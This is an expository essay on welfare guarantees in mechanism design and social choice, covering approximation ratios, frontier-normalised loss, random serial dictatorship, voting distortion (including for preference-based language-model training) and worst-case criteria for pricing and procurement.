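Sharing data links is an example with a short proof. Suppose n users each choose a link, and the users of a link divide its capacity equally. Take a link with k users in equilibrium and o users in the optimum. If one of those o users alone switched to it, she would share it with at most k + o users in total, including herself. Her speed in the optimum is therefore at most (k + o)/o times her speed after the switch. These factors add up to k + o over the link's o users, and to at most 2n over all links.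 Their average is thus at most 2, and so is their geometric mean, which never exceeds the average. In equilibrium, no user gains by switching, so the geometric mean of the users' speeds is at least half of the optimum. If speeds fall with the p-th power of the number of users, the guarantee is 1/2^p.

The method assumes that everybody gains something in every outcome other than the baseline. If one person gained nothing, the product would be zero however well the others did. The ratio also still depends on the baseline. If not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma were worth 0.5 to each player instead of 0, the ratio of the products would fall from 44 to 36 per cent. Refusing to compare people's gains determines only how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, so the size of the ratio depends on a convention. The product and the geometric mean rank outcomes identically, but in the original game the ratio is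 4/9 with the product and 2/3 with the geometric mean.

The way people's gains are combined can determine which policy looks better. In a small example by Shilov and colleagues, two travellers weigh time and money differently, and the planner considers a toll on the one congested road. The table shows the share of the optimum that the equilibrium achieves.

| Toll | Sum of savings | Product of savings | Smallest saving |
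|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 94.6% | 87.5% |

The Zurich model has 14,178 trips on 525 road segments. Tripling one of the tolls brought the equilibrium considerably closer to the optimum when measured by total savings, but the other two measures showed no such improvement. Judged by the worst-off group of travellers, no toll in the tested range did better than having none. The model counts toll payments as a cost to travellers and has a separate optimum for each toll, so a better ratio does not show that travellers are better off.

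### A measure of loss that needs no baseline

Gonczarowski and Segev take both the zero and the unit from the situation itself. They look at the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes and lotteries that nobody can improve on for one person without harming another. On this frontier, each person has a best and a worst utility, maxᵢ and minᵢ. They set the worst to 0 and the best to 1, then average over the n people:

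V(x) = (1/n) · sum of (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The loss at x is the highest possible V minus V(x). They call it the Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare.

Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a holiday together. Both like staying at home least, so home is not on the frontier.

| | Sea | City | Mountains | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 100 | 160 | 200 | 50 |
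| Ana, normalised | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ben, normalised | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average (V) | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Loss | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 | 1.05 |

Adding 1,000 to all of Ben's utilities, or dividing them by 20, would not change the last four rows. The comparison between losses also has a concrete meaning. The loss from going to the sea is a sixth of the loss from staying at home, so by this measure, going to the sea is exactly as good as rolling a die, staying at home on a six and going to the city otherwise.

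The measure also solves the problem of the access road. With many drivers on Pigou's roads, the best trip on the frontier takes almost no time, when one driver has the narrow road to herself, and the worst takes an hour. Selfish routing lengthens the average trip by a quarter of this range, so the loss is about 0.25, whether or not every trip also includes nine hours on the motorway.

Gonczarowski and Segev derive the formula from six axioms.

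| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pareto monotonicity | If everyone likes x at least as much as y, the loss at x is no higher, and it is lower if someone strictly prefers x. |
| Anonymity | Listing the people in a different order changes nothing. |
| Expected inefficiency | The loss of a lottery is the average loss of its outcomes. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing alternatives does not change the differences in loss between the others, as long as each person's best alternative and worst outcome on the frontier remain equally good. |
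| Population-size stability | Placing identical copies of a situation side by side, without any contact between them, does not change the differences in loss. |
| Feasibility | In every situation, some outcome or lottery has a loss of zero. |

The first, third and last axioms together imply that the loss is the shortfall in a weighted sum of utilities, with a positive weight for everyone. Independence ties each person's weight to her range on the frontier, anonymity makes the weights equal, and population-size stability links groups of different sizes. Only one positive factor remains free, and it must be the same in all situations. Without feasibility, the other axioms would allow adding 1 to every loss, and without population-size stability, they would allow multiplying each loss by 2ⁿ.

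One can therefore say that the worst loss under one mechanism is, for example, 28 per cent lower than under another. Gonczarowski and Segev compare ways of allocating objects without money in this way. But the loss is a difference that is not divided by the optimum, so existing bounds on ratios do not carry over automatically, and researchers have to adapt each proof.

### Objections to normalising

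An older rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that the worst of all alternatives gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. Kenneth Arrow called this "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951, because options that nobody would choose can affect the ranking. In the holiday example, the city has the highest total. But if Ben's utility from staying at home were −1,900, the other three options would score almost the same for him, and the sea would have the highest total.

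The frontier measure avoids this because staying at home is not on the frontier, but it still depends on extreme options on the frontier. Suppose Ana and Ben could also go to an opera festival, which Ana likes slightly more than the sea (11) and Ben detests (−1,900). The festival is Ana's favourite, so it belongs to the frontier, and the sea again replaces the city as the optimum. An analyst who forgets to list such an option, or lists one that was never available, gets different losses. Gonczarowski and Segev acknowledge that their axioms are debatable and that changing one could lead to a very different measure. If the independence axiom refers to each person's worst alternative overall instead of the worst on the frontier, the result is a loss measure for relative utilitarianism.

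Computer scientists often normalise utilities for more practical reasons. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) mentions that normalisation stops people from outweighing everyone else by reporting enormous utilities, and calls it a "trick of the trade" for obtaining reasonable guarantees. The paper also notes the criticisms that these guarantees hold only for normalised utilities and that adding up normalised utilities still compares one person's utility with another's.

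Giving everyone the same range is itself such a comparison. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls the choice of weights a non-trivial ethical challenge and finds that equal ranges lose their appeal when comparing situations with different sets of outcomes. It cites Dhillon and Mertens, who gave relative utilitarianism an axiomatic basis in 1999. They wanted the set of alternatives to include the best and worst that could happen to each person, within the limits of feasibility and justice, and a choice between three holidays is far too narrow for that.

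Utilities derived from lotteries depend partly on attitudes to risk. If Ben became more cautious, he would value the city more highly relative to a gamble between the sea and the mountains. His normalised utility for the city might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the loss from going to the sea would then rise from 0.175 to 0.325, even if he enjoyed each holiday as much as before. Gonczarowski and Segev cite Dhillon and Mertens's argument that this effect matters less for measuring and discussing policy than for a voting rule.

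The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that averaging over lotteries leaves out fairness. Tossing a coin between the sea and the mountains has the same loss as going to the sea, though only the coin gives Ben a chance of getting his favourite. Gonczarowski and Segev accept this because they want to measure the total loss, not how people share it.

The objection to equal ranges is most serious where a common unit already exists. Suppose one road plan saves Ana a minute, another saves Ben an hour, and the city can carry out only one. Each plan gives one person their best outcome and the other their worst, so once their ranges are made equal, both plans have a loss of zero. Anyone willing to compare minutes would choose Ben's plan. Normalising is easier to defend where people have no such unit, as when a city assigns school places without charging for them.

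## What can be guaranteed when people report only rankings?

When n people divide n objects by ranking them, the best guarantee is a fraction of the optimal welfare of order 1/√n. In an election with m candidates, a lottery can guarantee a fraction of order 1/√m, but a rule without randomness can guarantee only a fraction of order 1/m². The guarantees are much better if each voter's cost is their distance from the chosen candidate. Some rule always picks a candidate whose total cost is at most 3 times the lowest possible, and a lottery can keep the expected total cost to at most 2.1248 times the lowest.

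These numbers measure how much welfare is lost because information is missing. A ranking shows that someone prefers one room to another but not by how much, and welfare depends on how much. The benchmark is the first best, so some welfare would be lost even if everybody were honest and computation were unlimited. Since no useful guarantee is possible without a common scale, the results for objects usually assume that each person's utility is 0 for her worst object and 1 for her best.

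### Drawing lots for the right to choose

Random serial dictatorship puts people in a random order and lets each take her favourite remaining object. Colleges and governments use it to allocate housing, internships and school places. It is truthful, because a person's report affects neither her place in the order nor what is left when her turn comes.

Suppose three students share a flat.

| | Garden room | Street room | Basement |
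|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Emil | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fay | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

They all rank the rooms the same way, so each person gets each room with probability 1/3, and expected welfare is 1.37. The best allocation gives Dora the street room and one of the others the garden room, for a welfare of 1.9, so the mechanism achieves 72 per cent of the optimum.

The draw is inefficient even if we don't compare one person's utility with another's. Dora expects 0.63 from it, and Emil and Fay expect 0.37 each. If Dora took the street room and the other two tossed a coin for the garden room, she would get 0.9 and they would expect 0.5 each, so all three would be better off. But once the draw is over, no swap can help both sides, since all three rank the rooms in the same order.

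No mechanism that uses only rankings can reliably do better in this flat, because three identical rankings don't reveal which student would be happy with the street room. A mechanism could favour Dora by name, but Emil might be the one with her preferences. As the 0.9 approaches 1 and the 0.1 approaches 0, the ratio falls to 2/3. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) show in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* that this is the worst case for three people.

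Asking about the strength of preferences, as well as rankings, can raise the guarantee for three people slightly, from 0.667 to 0.699. In the mechanism that achieves this, the first person in the random order states her utility α for her second choice. She gets her favourite with probability (6 − 2α³)/8, her second choice with probability (1 + 3α²)/8, and otherwise her last choice. Claiming a higher α makes the last choice less likely but also lowers her chance of getting her favourite, and the formulas balance these effects so that she does best by stating α truthfully.

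### Why the share shrinks as the group grows

Suppose 100 people all rank 100 rooms in the same order. Ten of them are flexible, and the i-th of these values the i best rooms at almost 1 and the others at almost 0. The remaining 90 people care only about the best room. The optimum is about 10, reached by giving the i-th flexible person the i-th best room. Under random serial dictatorship, everyone gets each room with probability 1/100, so the flexible people expect 0.55 in total and the others 0.90, which together is 14.5 per cent of the optimum. With n people, of whom about √(2n) are flexible, the share is about 1.4/√n.

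The proof that random serial dictatorship always secures a share of this order has two steps. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first show that they can find the worst case by considering only utilities close to 0 or 1. Moving all of one person's intermediate utilities up or down together doesn't change her ranking, so the allocation stays the same. At least one direction doesn't raise the ratio, so they can keep moving utilities until no intermediate ones are left.

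For the second step, let k be the number of people who get an object worth about 1 to them in the optimal assignment, so the optimum is about k. Call one of these people safe as long as she has not chosen yet and her optimal object is still available. A safe person gets at least about 1 on her turn. Each turn removes at most two safe people, the one who chooses and the one whose optimal object she takes. After l turns, at least k − 2l of the remaining n − l people are safe, so the next turn adds at least (k − 2l)/(n − l) on average. The first k/2 turns together add at least k²/(4n), or k/(4n) of the optimum.

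The share is also at least 1/k, because the first person always gets her favourite. Whatever k is, one of these two bounds is at least 1/(2√n), which guarantees a share of at least 5 per cent for 100 people. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use a looser constant.

They also prove that no truthful mechanism achieves a share of a higher order, even if it asks people how strongly they prefer each object. If a mechanism reserved objects for people who claimed to love them, those who liked them only moderately would make the same claim to avoid getting something worse.

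*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* points out that if an outcome secures a share α of the highest total of scaled utilities, no other outcome can give everybody more than 1/α times as much utility. This stays true if we multiply any person's utilities by a positive number, so it doesn't depend on comparing people, though it still depends on where each person's zero is set. In the flat, the guarantee of 2/3 means that no other lottery could raise everyone's expected utility by more than half. The better lottery raises Dora's by 42 per cent and the others' by 36 per cent.

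### The same mechanism measured by a difference

Gonczarowski and Segev apply their additive measure, which takes its scale from the Pareto frontier, to the same problem. When all rankings agree, every assignment is on the frontier, so the scale still runs from the worst room to the best. In the table, the number of flexible people among the 100 varies.

| Flexible people | Optimal total | Expected total | Ratio | Loss per person |
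|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 | 14.5% | 0.09 |
| 50 | 50 | 13.25 | 26.5% | 0.37 |
| 99 | 99 | 49.51 | 50.0% | 0.49 |

The row with the worst ratio has the smallest loss per person. With ten flexible people, a perfect planner could please only ten out of 100, so disappointing most of those ten makes the ratio much worse but barely changes the average over all 100. With 99 flexible people, the planner could please nearly everyone, and the draw disappoints half of them.

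The last row is essentially Gonczarowski and Segev's proof that every mechanism based on rankings loses at least 1/2 − 1/n in some case. For the upper bound on random serial dictatorship, they show that the frontier scale cannot make the worst loss larger than the scale from 0 to 1 does, and then reuse the count of safe people. Subtracting the guaranteed welfare from k, instead of dividing by k, gives a loss per person of at most

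2y · ln(1/y), where y = 1 − k/(2n).

This is largest when k = n, where it equals ln 2, about 0.69. Since 0.5 is 72 per cent of 0.69, no mechanism based on rankings can have a worst-case loss more than about 28 per cent below that of random serial dictatorship.

So the mechanism looks hopeless in large groups when judged by the ratio, but nearly as good as any alternative when judged by the difference. A loss of 0.5 is still large in absolute terms, because it means that people on average miss half the distance between their worst and best efficient outcomes. The mechanism also looks better by the ratio once we compare it with the alternatives. It guarantees at least 1/(2√n), and no mechanism based on rankings can guarantee more than about 1.4/√n, which is less than three times as much.

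Calculating the loss of an actual allocation requires knowing the worst object that each person could get in any efficient assignment. Gonczarowski and Segev found a fast method for finding this object, even though deciding whether a person gets a particular object in some efficient assignment is NP-complete. The method starts at the bottom of the person's list and moves up, stopping at the first object that would let everyone else have something they prefer to it.

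### Electing one candidate

In voting, the usual measure is distortion, the largest possible ratio of the optimal welfare to the winner's expected welfare across all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 4 is an approximation ratio of one quarter. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for elections where each voter's utilities for the candidates add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) generalises that model.

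Suppose 900 voters choose among ten candidates. Ward is the first choice of 108 voters, and eight others are the first choice of 99 each. Everybody ranks Bell second. Under plurality, which counts only first choices, Ward wins. Now suppose Ward's supporters value every candidate at 0.1, while the other 792 voters value Bell and their own favourite at 1/2 each and Ward at 0. Bell's total value is 406.8, about 38 times Ward's total of 10.8.

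A large majority prefers Bell to any other candidate, but electing Bell could still have infinite distortion. The same rankings fit voters who value their favourite at 1 and everyone else at 0, in which case Bell would be worth nothing to anybody. Whichever candidate a rule without randomness elects here may turn out at least about this badly.

With m candidates, the distortion of plurality is at most m². The winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them values her favourite at 1/m or more, so the winner's total value is at least 1/m² of the highest possible total. No deterministic rule has distortion of lower order than m². In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider it a major drawback that the framework favours plurality, which few voting theorists like, and assigns infinite distortion to every rule that elects a candidate who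 beats all the others by majority whenever there is one.

Lotteries reduce the distortion to the order of √m. To see why they can't do better, suppose there are 1,000 voters and 100 candidates, and ten of the candidates are each the first choice of 100 voters. At least one of those ten, say Ames, has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning. If Ames's supporters value Ames at 1 and the other candidates at 0, while the other 900 voters value every candidate at 0.01, Ames has a total value of 109 and any other candidate has 9. Expected welfare is then at most 19, so the distortion is at least 5.7.

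### When costs are distances

Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proposed a different restriction in 2015. They assumed that voters and candidates are points in some unknown space, such as a map or a set of political positions. A voter's cost is her distance to the winner, and she ranks candidates from nearest to farthest.

Suppose a council has to build a library in one of two villages, A and B, which are 20 kilometres apart. Half the voters live in B and prefer B. The other half live midway and slightly prefer A. If the council chooses A, the average distance is 15 kilometres, but if it chooses B, the average is 5. The votes are tied, so a rule that chose B would do just as badly if the voters who prefer A lived in A and the others lived midway. Any rule that doesn't use randomness therefore has a distortion of at least 3. Tossing a coin gives an average of 10 kilometres, a distortion of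 2.

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that some deterministic rule always achieves a ratio of at most 3, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved it in 2020. Kizilkaya and Kempe later introduced a rule, Plurality Veto, that makes the proof very short. Each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then go one at a time, each removing one point from their least favorite candidate who still has points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

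When a voter v strikes a point, the winner w still has one, so v likes w at least as much as the candidate t whom she strikes. That point came from a voter u who ranked t first. If o is the optimal candidate and d is distance, then

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o).

The middle step goes from v to t through o and u, and the last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to o. Each voter strikes one point and contributes one, so summing over all voters gives a total cost of at most 3 times the optimum.

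This much better guarantee depends on a strong assumption. Gölz and colleagues note that it implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y too. That is plausible for libraries but not for music. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) answers that the space need not be realistic. A rule that does well in every space that fits the rankings is at least unlikely to behave unreasonably.

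### Lotteries that beat 3

Electing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of just under 3, and for years nobody found a lottery that did better by a fixed amount in elections of every size. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu, 2023) achieved 2.753. In August 2026, two independent papers lowered the record to 2.5, and Nisarg Shah then lowered it to 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026). Cai and colleagues hold the current record of 2.1248, and they credit the main ideas of the analysis to OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can achieve a distortion below 2.1126.

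Their rule comes from a game in which a defender draws k candidates from a lottery, a challenger names one candidate, and a random voter picks her favourite among all k + 1. The rule draws the winner once from the defender's equilibrium lottery. The distortion is 3 for k = 1 and 7/3 for k = 2. If a voter prefers the challenger to candidates who hold a share r of the lottery's probability, the challenger wins her vote with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues replaced r^k with a function of r chosen to minimise the distortion.

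Such a lottery may give some chance to many candidates, including ones whom most voters reject. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that some lottery over two candidates always has a ratio at least a fixed amount below 3. The proven improvement is very small, but if one candidate is the first choice of half the voters, they prove a ratio of 7/3. No rule that randomises over only two candidates can guarantee a ratio below 7/3 in general.

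### Training language models from comparisons

Developers of language models often ask users which of two answers they prefer and train the model on the replies. Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to this process. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), so her choices are less random when β is high. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

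(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on the game above with k = 1, achieves exactly this. The more common reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its original behaviour.

The bound doesn't grow with the number of options, as it does in elections with normalised utilities, because random choices carry some information about the intensity of preferences. But they understate strong preferences. At β = 5, a user whose utilities for two answers differ by 1 picks her preferred answer 99 per cent of the time, while a user whose utilities differ by 0.1 does so 62 per cent of the time. A difference ten times as large therefore moves the probability only about four times as far from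 one half. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group in a given list at once by letting the model answer different users differently. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, this cut the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

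## What does a guarantee of one half tell a designer?

A mechanism with a guarantee of one half achieves at least half of the benchmark in every case of the stated class, whether the stakes are large or small. The designer cannot infer from this guarantee what the mechanism achieves in a typical case, how much money or time it may lose, or who bears the loss. If she doesn't know the conditions in which the mechanism will operate, she could also judge it by its worst-case level, which is the lowest value it might produce, or by its worst-case regret, which is the most it might lose compared with the benchmark. These measures often lead to different choices of design.

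### Three ways to choose a price

Hartline compares the measures in an example about revenue. A seller has one item and one buyer, and she knows only that the buyer values the item at somewhere between 1 and 100. She may choose her price at random. Her benchmark is the revenue she could earn if she knew how the buyer's value was distributed.

To maximize her worst-case revenue, the seller always asks 1. The buyer accepts, and no rule can guarantee more because his value may be only 1.

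For the best worst-case ratio, she asks 1 with probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln 100), about 0.18, and otherwise draws a price p up to 100 with density ρ/p. A buyer with value v accepts any price up to v, so her expected revenue is

ρ · 1 + ∫₁ᵛ p · (ρ/p) dp = ρ · v.

The seller gets 18 per cent of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. No rule can guarantee a higher ratio, because if the buyer's value is 100 with probability ρ and otherwise has density ρ/v, every price earns on average 18 per cent of what a seller who knew the value would earn.

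To minimize her worst-case regret, the seller draws a random price p between 100/e, about 37, and 100, with density 1/p. A buyer whose value v is above 37 then pays v − 37 on average, and a buyer with a lower value pays nothing. Her expected revenue is therefore never more than 37 below the buyer's value.

| Rule chosen for | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret | Average revenue if values are uniform |
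|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |
| Ratio | 0.18 | 0.18 | 82 | 9 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 37 | 20 |

The last column assumes that all values between 1 and 100 are equally likely. A seller who knew this would ask 50 and earn 25 on average.

If the seller has no use for the item, a price of 1 is optimal for welfare by all three yardsticks, because the item always sells at that price. The yardsticks can produce different welfare rankings when no single design is best in every case. Suppose a designer doesn't know whether her market will be small, with an optimal welfare of 10, or large, with an optimal welfare of 1,000.

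| Design | Welfare if small | Welfare if large | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 400 | 40% | 600 |
| B | 6 | 600 | 60% | 400 |
| C | 2 | 900 | 20% | 100 |

A has the best worst-case level, B the best ratio and C the smallest regret. The worst-case level depends only on the small market, and the regret depends only on the large one.

### Stakes of any size

Hartline's main argument for ratios is that they can distinguish between designs whatever the scale of values, provided that some designs secure a positive fraction of the optimum at every scale. The worst-case level cannot do this if values can be arbitrarily small, because it is then zero for every design. Regret has a similar problem if values can be arbitrarily large, because it is then unlimited for any design that ever loses a fixed share of the optimum.

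This isn't always possible. In the pricing example, the best ratio falls to 7 per cent if values can be as high as a million, and it approaches zero as the limit rises. Adding a second bidder solves the problem if the two bidders' values are independent draws from the same unknown distribution and very high values are not too common. A second-price auction then earns at least half as much as the best auction for that distribution. With n bidders, the fraction is at least 1 − 1/n.

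Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2025), in *Scale-robust Auctions*, prove that a designer who wants the best ratio at every scale loses nothing by using only rules that ignore scale. Under such rules, doubling all bids never changes who wins. A fixed entry fee of 100 euros, by contrast, would hardly matter in an auction of houses but would ruin an auction of books. Among truthful rules that never sell to the lower of two bidders, the best one runs a second-price auction 81 per cent of the time and otherwise offers the item to the higher bidder at 2.447 times the other's bid. This raises the revenue guarantee from 50 to 52.4 per cent.

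The improvement lowers welfare. The second-price auction is fully efficient, but the new rule's markup leaves the item unsold when the two values are close. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the new rule loses about 11 per cent of the optimal welfare.

### When a level or a regret is more useful

Carroll's 2017 result on selling several goods to one buyer uses the worst-case level of expected revenue. The seller knows how the buyer's value for each good is distributed, but not how the values are related. If she prices each good separately, her expected revenue is the same however they are related, because the buyer's decision about one good depends only on his value for that good. Carroll proved that no bundle or menu of offers can guarantee more. The level is informative here because the scale is known. In *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, Carroll (2018) argues that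 the right criterion is whichever one expresses useful insights, which can vary between applications.

Regret works better for combining experts' forecasts when nobody knows how much their information overlaps. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the yardsticks for this problem, using a forecaster who knows the overlap as the benchmark. The worst case for the level is that the experts know nothing, and then no method can do well. The worst case for the ratio is that the benchmark is almost never wrong. Suppose its average error is 0.0001 and a method's error is 0.01. The method's error is a hundred times as large, although both are excellent, and its regret is only 0.0099. The paper finds that minimising regret makes a method take account of a wide range of forecasts, while the other two yardsticks focus on one or two extreme ones.

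A design that is best by one yardstick may do badly by another. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) measures this for pricing rules, comparing each rule's result on three yardsticks (level, regret and ratio) with the best possible result on each. If the seller knows the average value and an upper limit, the rules designed for level, regret and ratio can fall to 58, 44 and 68 per cent of the best possible, respectively, on some yardstick. A compromise rule always reaches at least 92 per cent on all three. If the seller knows only the range of values, the three rules can fall to 33, 0 and 31 per cent, and the compromise rule reaches at least 58 per cent.

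In Hartline's example, even picking one of the three rules at random is a decent compromise. It guarantees a revenue of 0.39, a ratio of 0.07 and a regret of at most 73. On each measure, it achieves at least 38 per cent of the best possible result, while the ratio rule achieves only 18 per cent on guaranteed revenue.

### Which features matter

Hartline (2010), in *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, defends guarantees such as one half as a way to learn which features of a problem matter. A feature is a detail if designs without it can still secure a constant fraction of the optimum; otherwise, a good design needs it.

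*Mechanism Design and Approximation* (Hartline, 2013) applies this test to welfare when n people want one item. Without payments, everyone would claim to value the item enormously, and no mechanism can guarantee more welfare than drawing lots. Drawing lots achieves only 1/n of the optimal welfare if one person values the item at 1 and the others value it at almost nothing. A second-price auction achieves the optimum, so payments matter a great deal.

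Competition between bidders matters much less. Suppose n bidders' values are independent draws from one known distribution. The seller posts a price that each bidder would accept with probability 1/n and sells to the first who accepts. Let a be the average value of those who would accept. The optimal allocation gives each bidder the item with probability 1/n, so each contributes at most a/n to expected welfare, and the optimum is at most a. At the posted price, the item sells with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − 1/e, and the buyer's value averages a. The posted price therefore achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum without any bidding.

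By the same test, Hartline and colleagues treat private information as more of a detail, because it reduces welfare in a first-price auction by at most 37 per cent. They treat unpriced externalities as critical because these can eliminate nearly all of it.

A design that is optimal under the designer's assumptions may also do badly if those assumptions are slightly wrong. In an example from Carroll, a seller expects a buyer to value an item at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which earns 4/3 on average. But if the middle value is really 1.99, this price earns only 2/3. A price of 1.9 would earn about 1.27 in both cases.

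Hartline uses a constant fraction as the dividing line between good and bad mechanisms, but this standard can mislead in small problems. A guarantee of 1/√m, where m is the number of goods, fails the test, although it is 20 per cent for 25 goods. The guarantee of 1/120 for buyers with subadditive values passes, but it is higher than 1/√m only when there are more than 14,400 goods.

### Is half good enough?

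Hartline himself raises the objection that a seller would be disappointed to hear that her new mechanism may earn only half of the profit she could have made. Such a guarantee is especially hard to call a success in a large market, where standard mechanisms often approach full efficiency.

Hartline replies that one half is a lower bound over all cases, and that the seller can simulate her own case to see how much better the mechanism does there. The losses researchers have measured are mostly well below the worst case. If nobody understands the optimal mechanism, the seller's alternative is an improvised one with no guarantee. She can simulate both and use the better one, so the guarantee still holds. These are good replies, but a simulation requires data about values, and a seller with plenty of data needs a worst-case guarantee least. The guarantee is most useful in small markets, where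 data is scarce and the results for large markets don't apply.

A weaker reply is that mechanisms with such guarantees are common in practice because they are close enough to optimal. For instance, eBay sellers set one reserve price for all bidders, although some bidders are known to be more reliable than others. Hartline justifies this with a theorem that a single well-chosen reserve price yields at least a quarter of the optimal revenue. But sellers would probably have noticed if they were earning only a quarter of what they could. The format has more likely lasted because it does much better than the theorem guarantees.

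Hartline also suggests that simple mechanisms may withstand problems that the model leaves out, such as collusion. This robustness has to be proved separately for each problem, since even a 99 per cent guarantee can disappear when a bidder can invest beforehand.

### Equal worst cases, different results

Two designs with the same guarantee can perform differently outside the worst case. If a manager found the optimal assignment of workers to jobs and then tossed a coin to decide whether to cancel it, expected welfare would always be half the optimum. The greedy rule has the same approximation ratio, but it usually does much better.

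The economist Tilman Börgers made a related objection in 2017. A design with the best possible worst case may be weakly dominated, meaning that another design is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose a city values 4 units of some service at 32 and 6 units at 42, and it can buy only one of these amounts. The supplier's cost per unit may be anything up to 6. If the city offers 24 for 4 units, the supplier always accepts and the city gains 8. No offer can guarantee it more. But the city could also give the supplier the option of delivering 6 units for 32 instead. A supplier whose unit cost is below 4 would do so, and the city would gain 10. The worst case is still 8, so the two designs are equal by that measure. Carroll accepts the objection but thinks that we can often still learn something useful from the simpler design.

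Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* shows that a continuum of procurement contracts can achieve the best worst-case guarantee. The buyer can shortlist these contracts and pick the one that does best under her own estimate of demand and costs. If the estimate is wrong, she still has the guarantee.

The worst case may also never occur. Carroll reports the objection that real decision-makers rarely maximise their worst-case result, and replies that they rarely have a complete set of probabilities either. According to *Competitive Auctions*, worst-case analysis is the only way to prove guarantees under total uncertainty. But most designers know something, and what they know can matter a lot. In the pricing example with uniform values, the ratio rule earns 36 per cent of what the best price would earn, and the regret rule earns 80 per cent. If the buyer's value never exceeds 30, however, the regret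 rule never makes a sale. A seller with even a rough idea of the likely values should use that knowledge.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose ten people could each gain 10 from a policy. The policy achieves half of the optimum if everyone gains 5, or if five people gain 10 each and the others gain nothing. The ratio compares only total gains, so it doesn't show how they are distributed.

The guarantee does not specify how the gain is divided, which matters when the designer can choose who gains. Suppose a government values q units of a service at 2√q, and each unit costs the supplier an amount θ that only the supplier knows. The government offers to pay a share z of the service's value and lets the supplier choose the quantity. The supplier maximises 2z√q − θq, so it chooses √q = z/θ. The highest possible total gain is 1/θ, and for every θ it is divided in the following proportions.

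| Share of value paid (z) | Government's gain, 2z(1 − z) | Supplier's gain, z² | Lost, (1 − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3/4 | 37.5% | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris prove in *Procurement without Priors* (2025) that paying a constant share of the value gives the buyer the best guaranteed ratio among all mechanisms. In this example the best share is one half, which secures half of the possible gains for the government and three quarters for the two sides together. A designer who cared only about total welfare would pay the full value and achieve all of the possible gains, but the government would get none of them.

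The same choice arises when a regulator has to control a monopolist without knowing its costs or the demand for its product. Pavan summarises a result by Guo and Shmaya on the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If only consumers' gains count, the best policy is to cap the price at half the highest value that any consumer might place on the product. If the firm's profit counts just as much, the best policy is to pay the firm a subsidy for each unit it sells, up to a fixed total.
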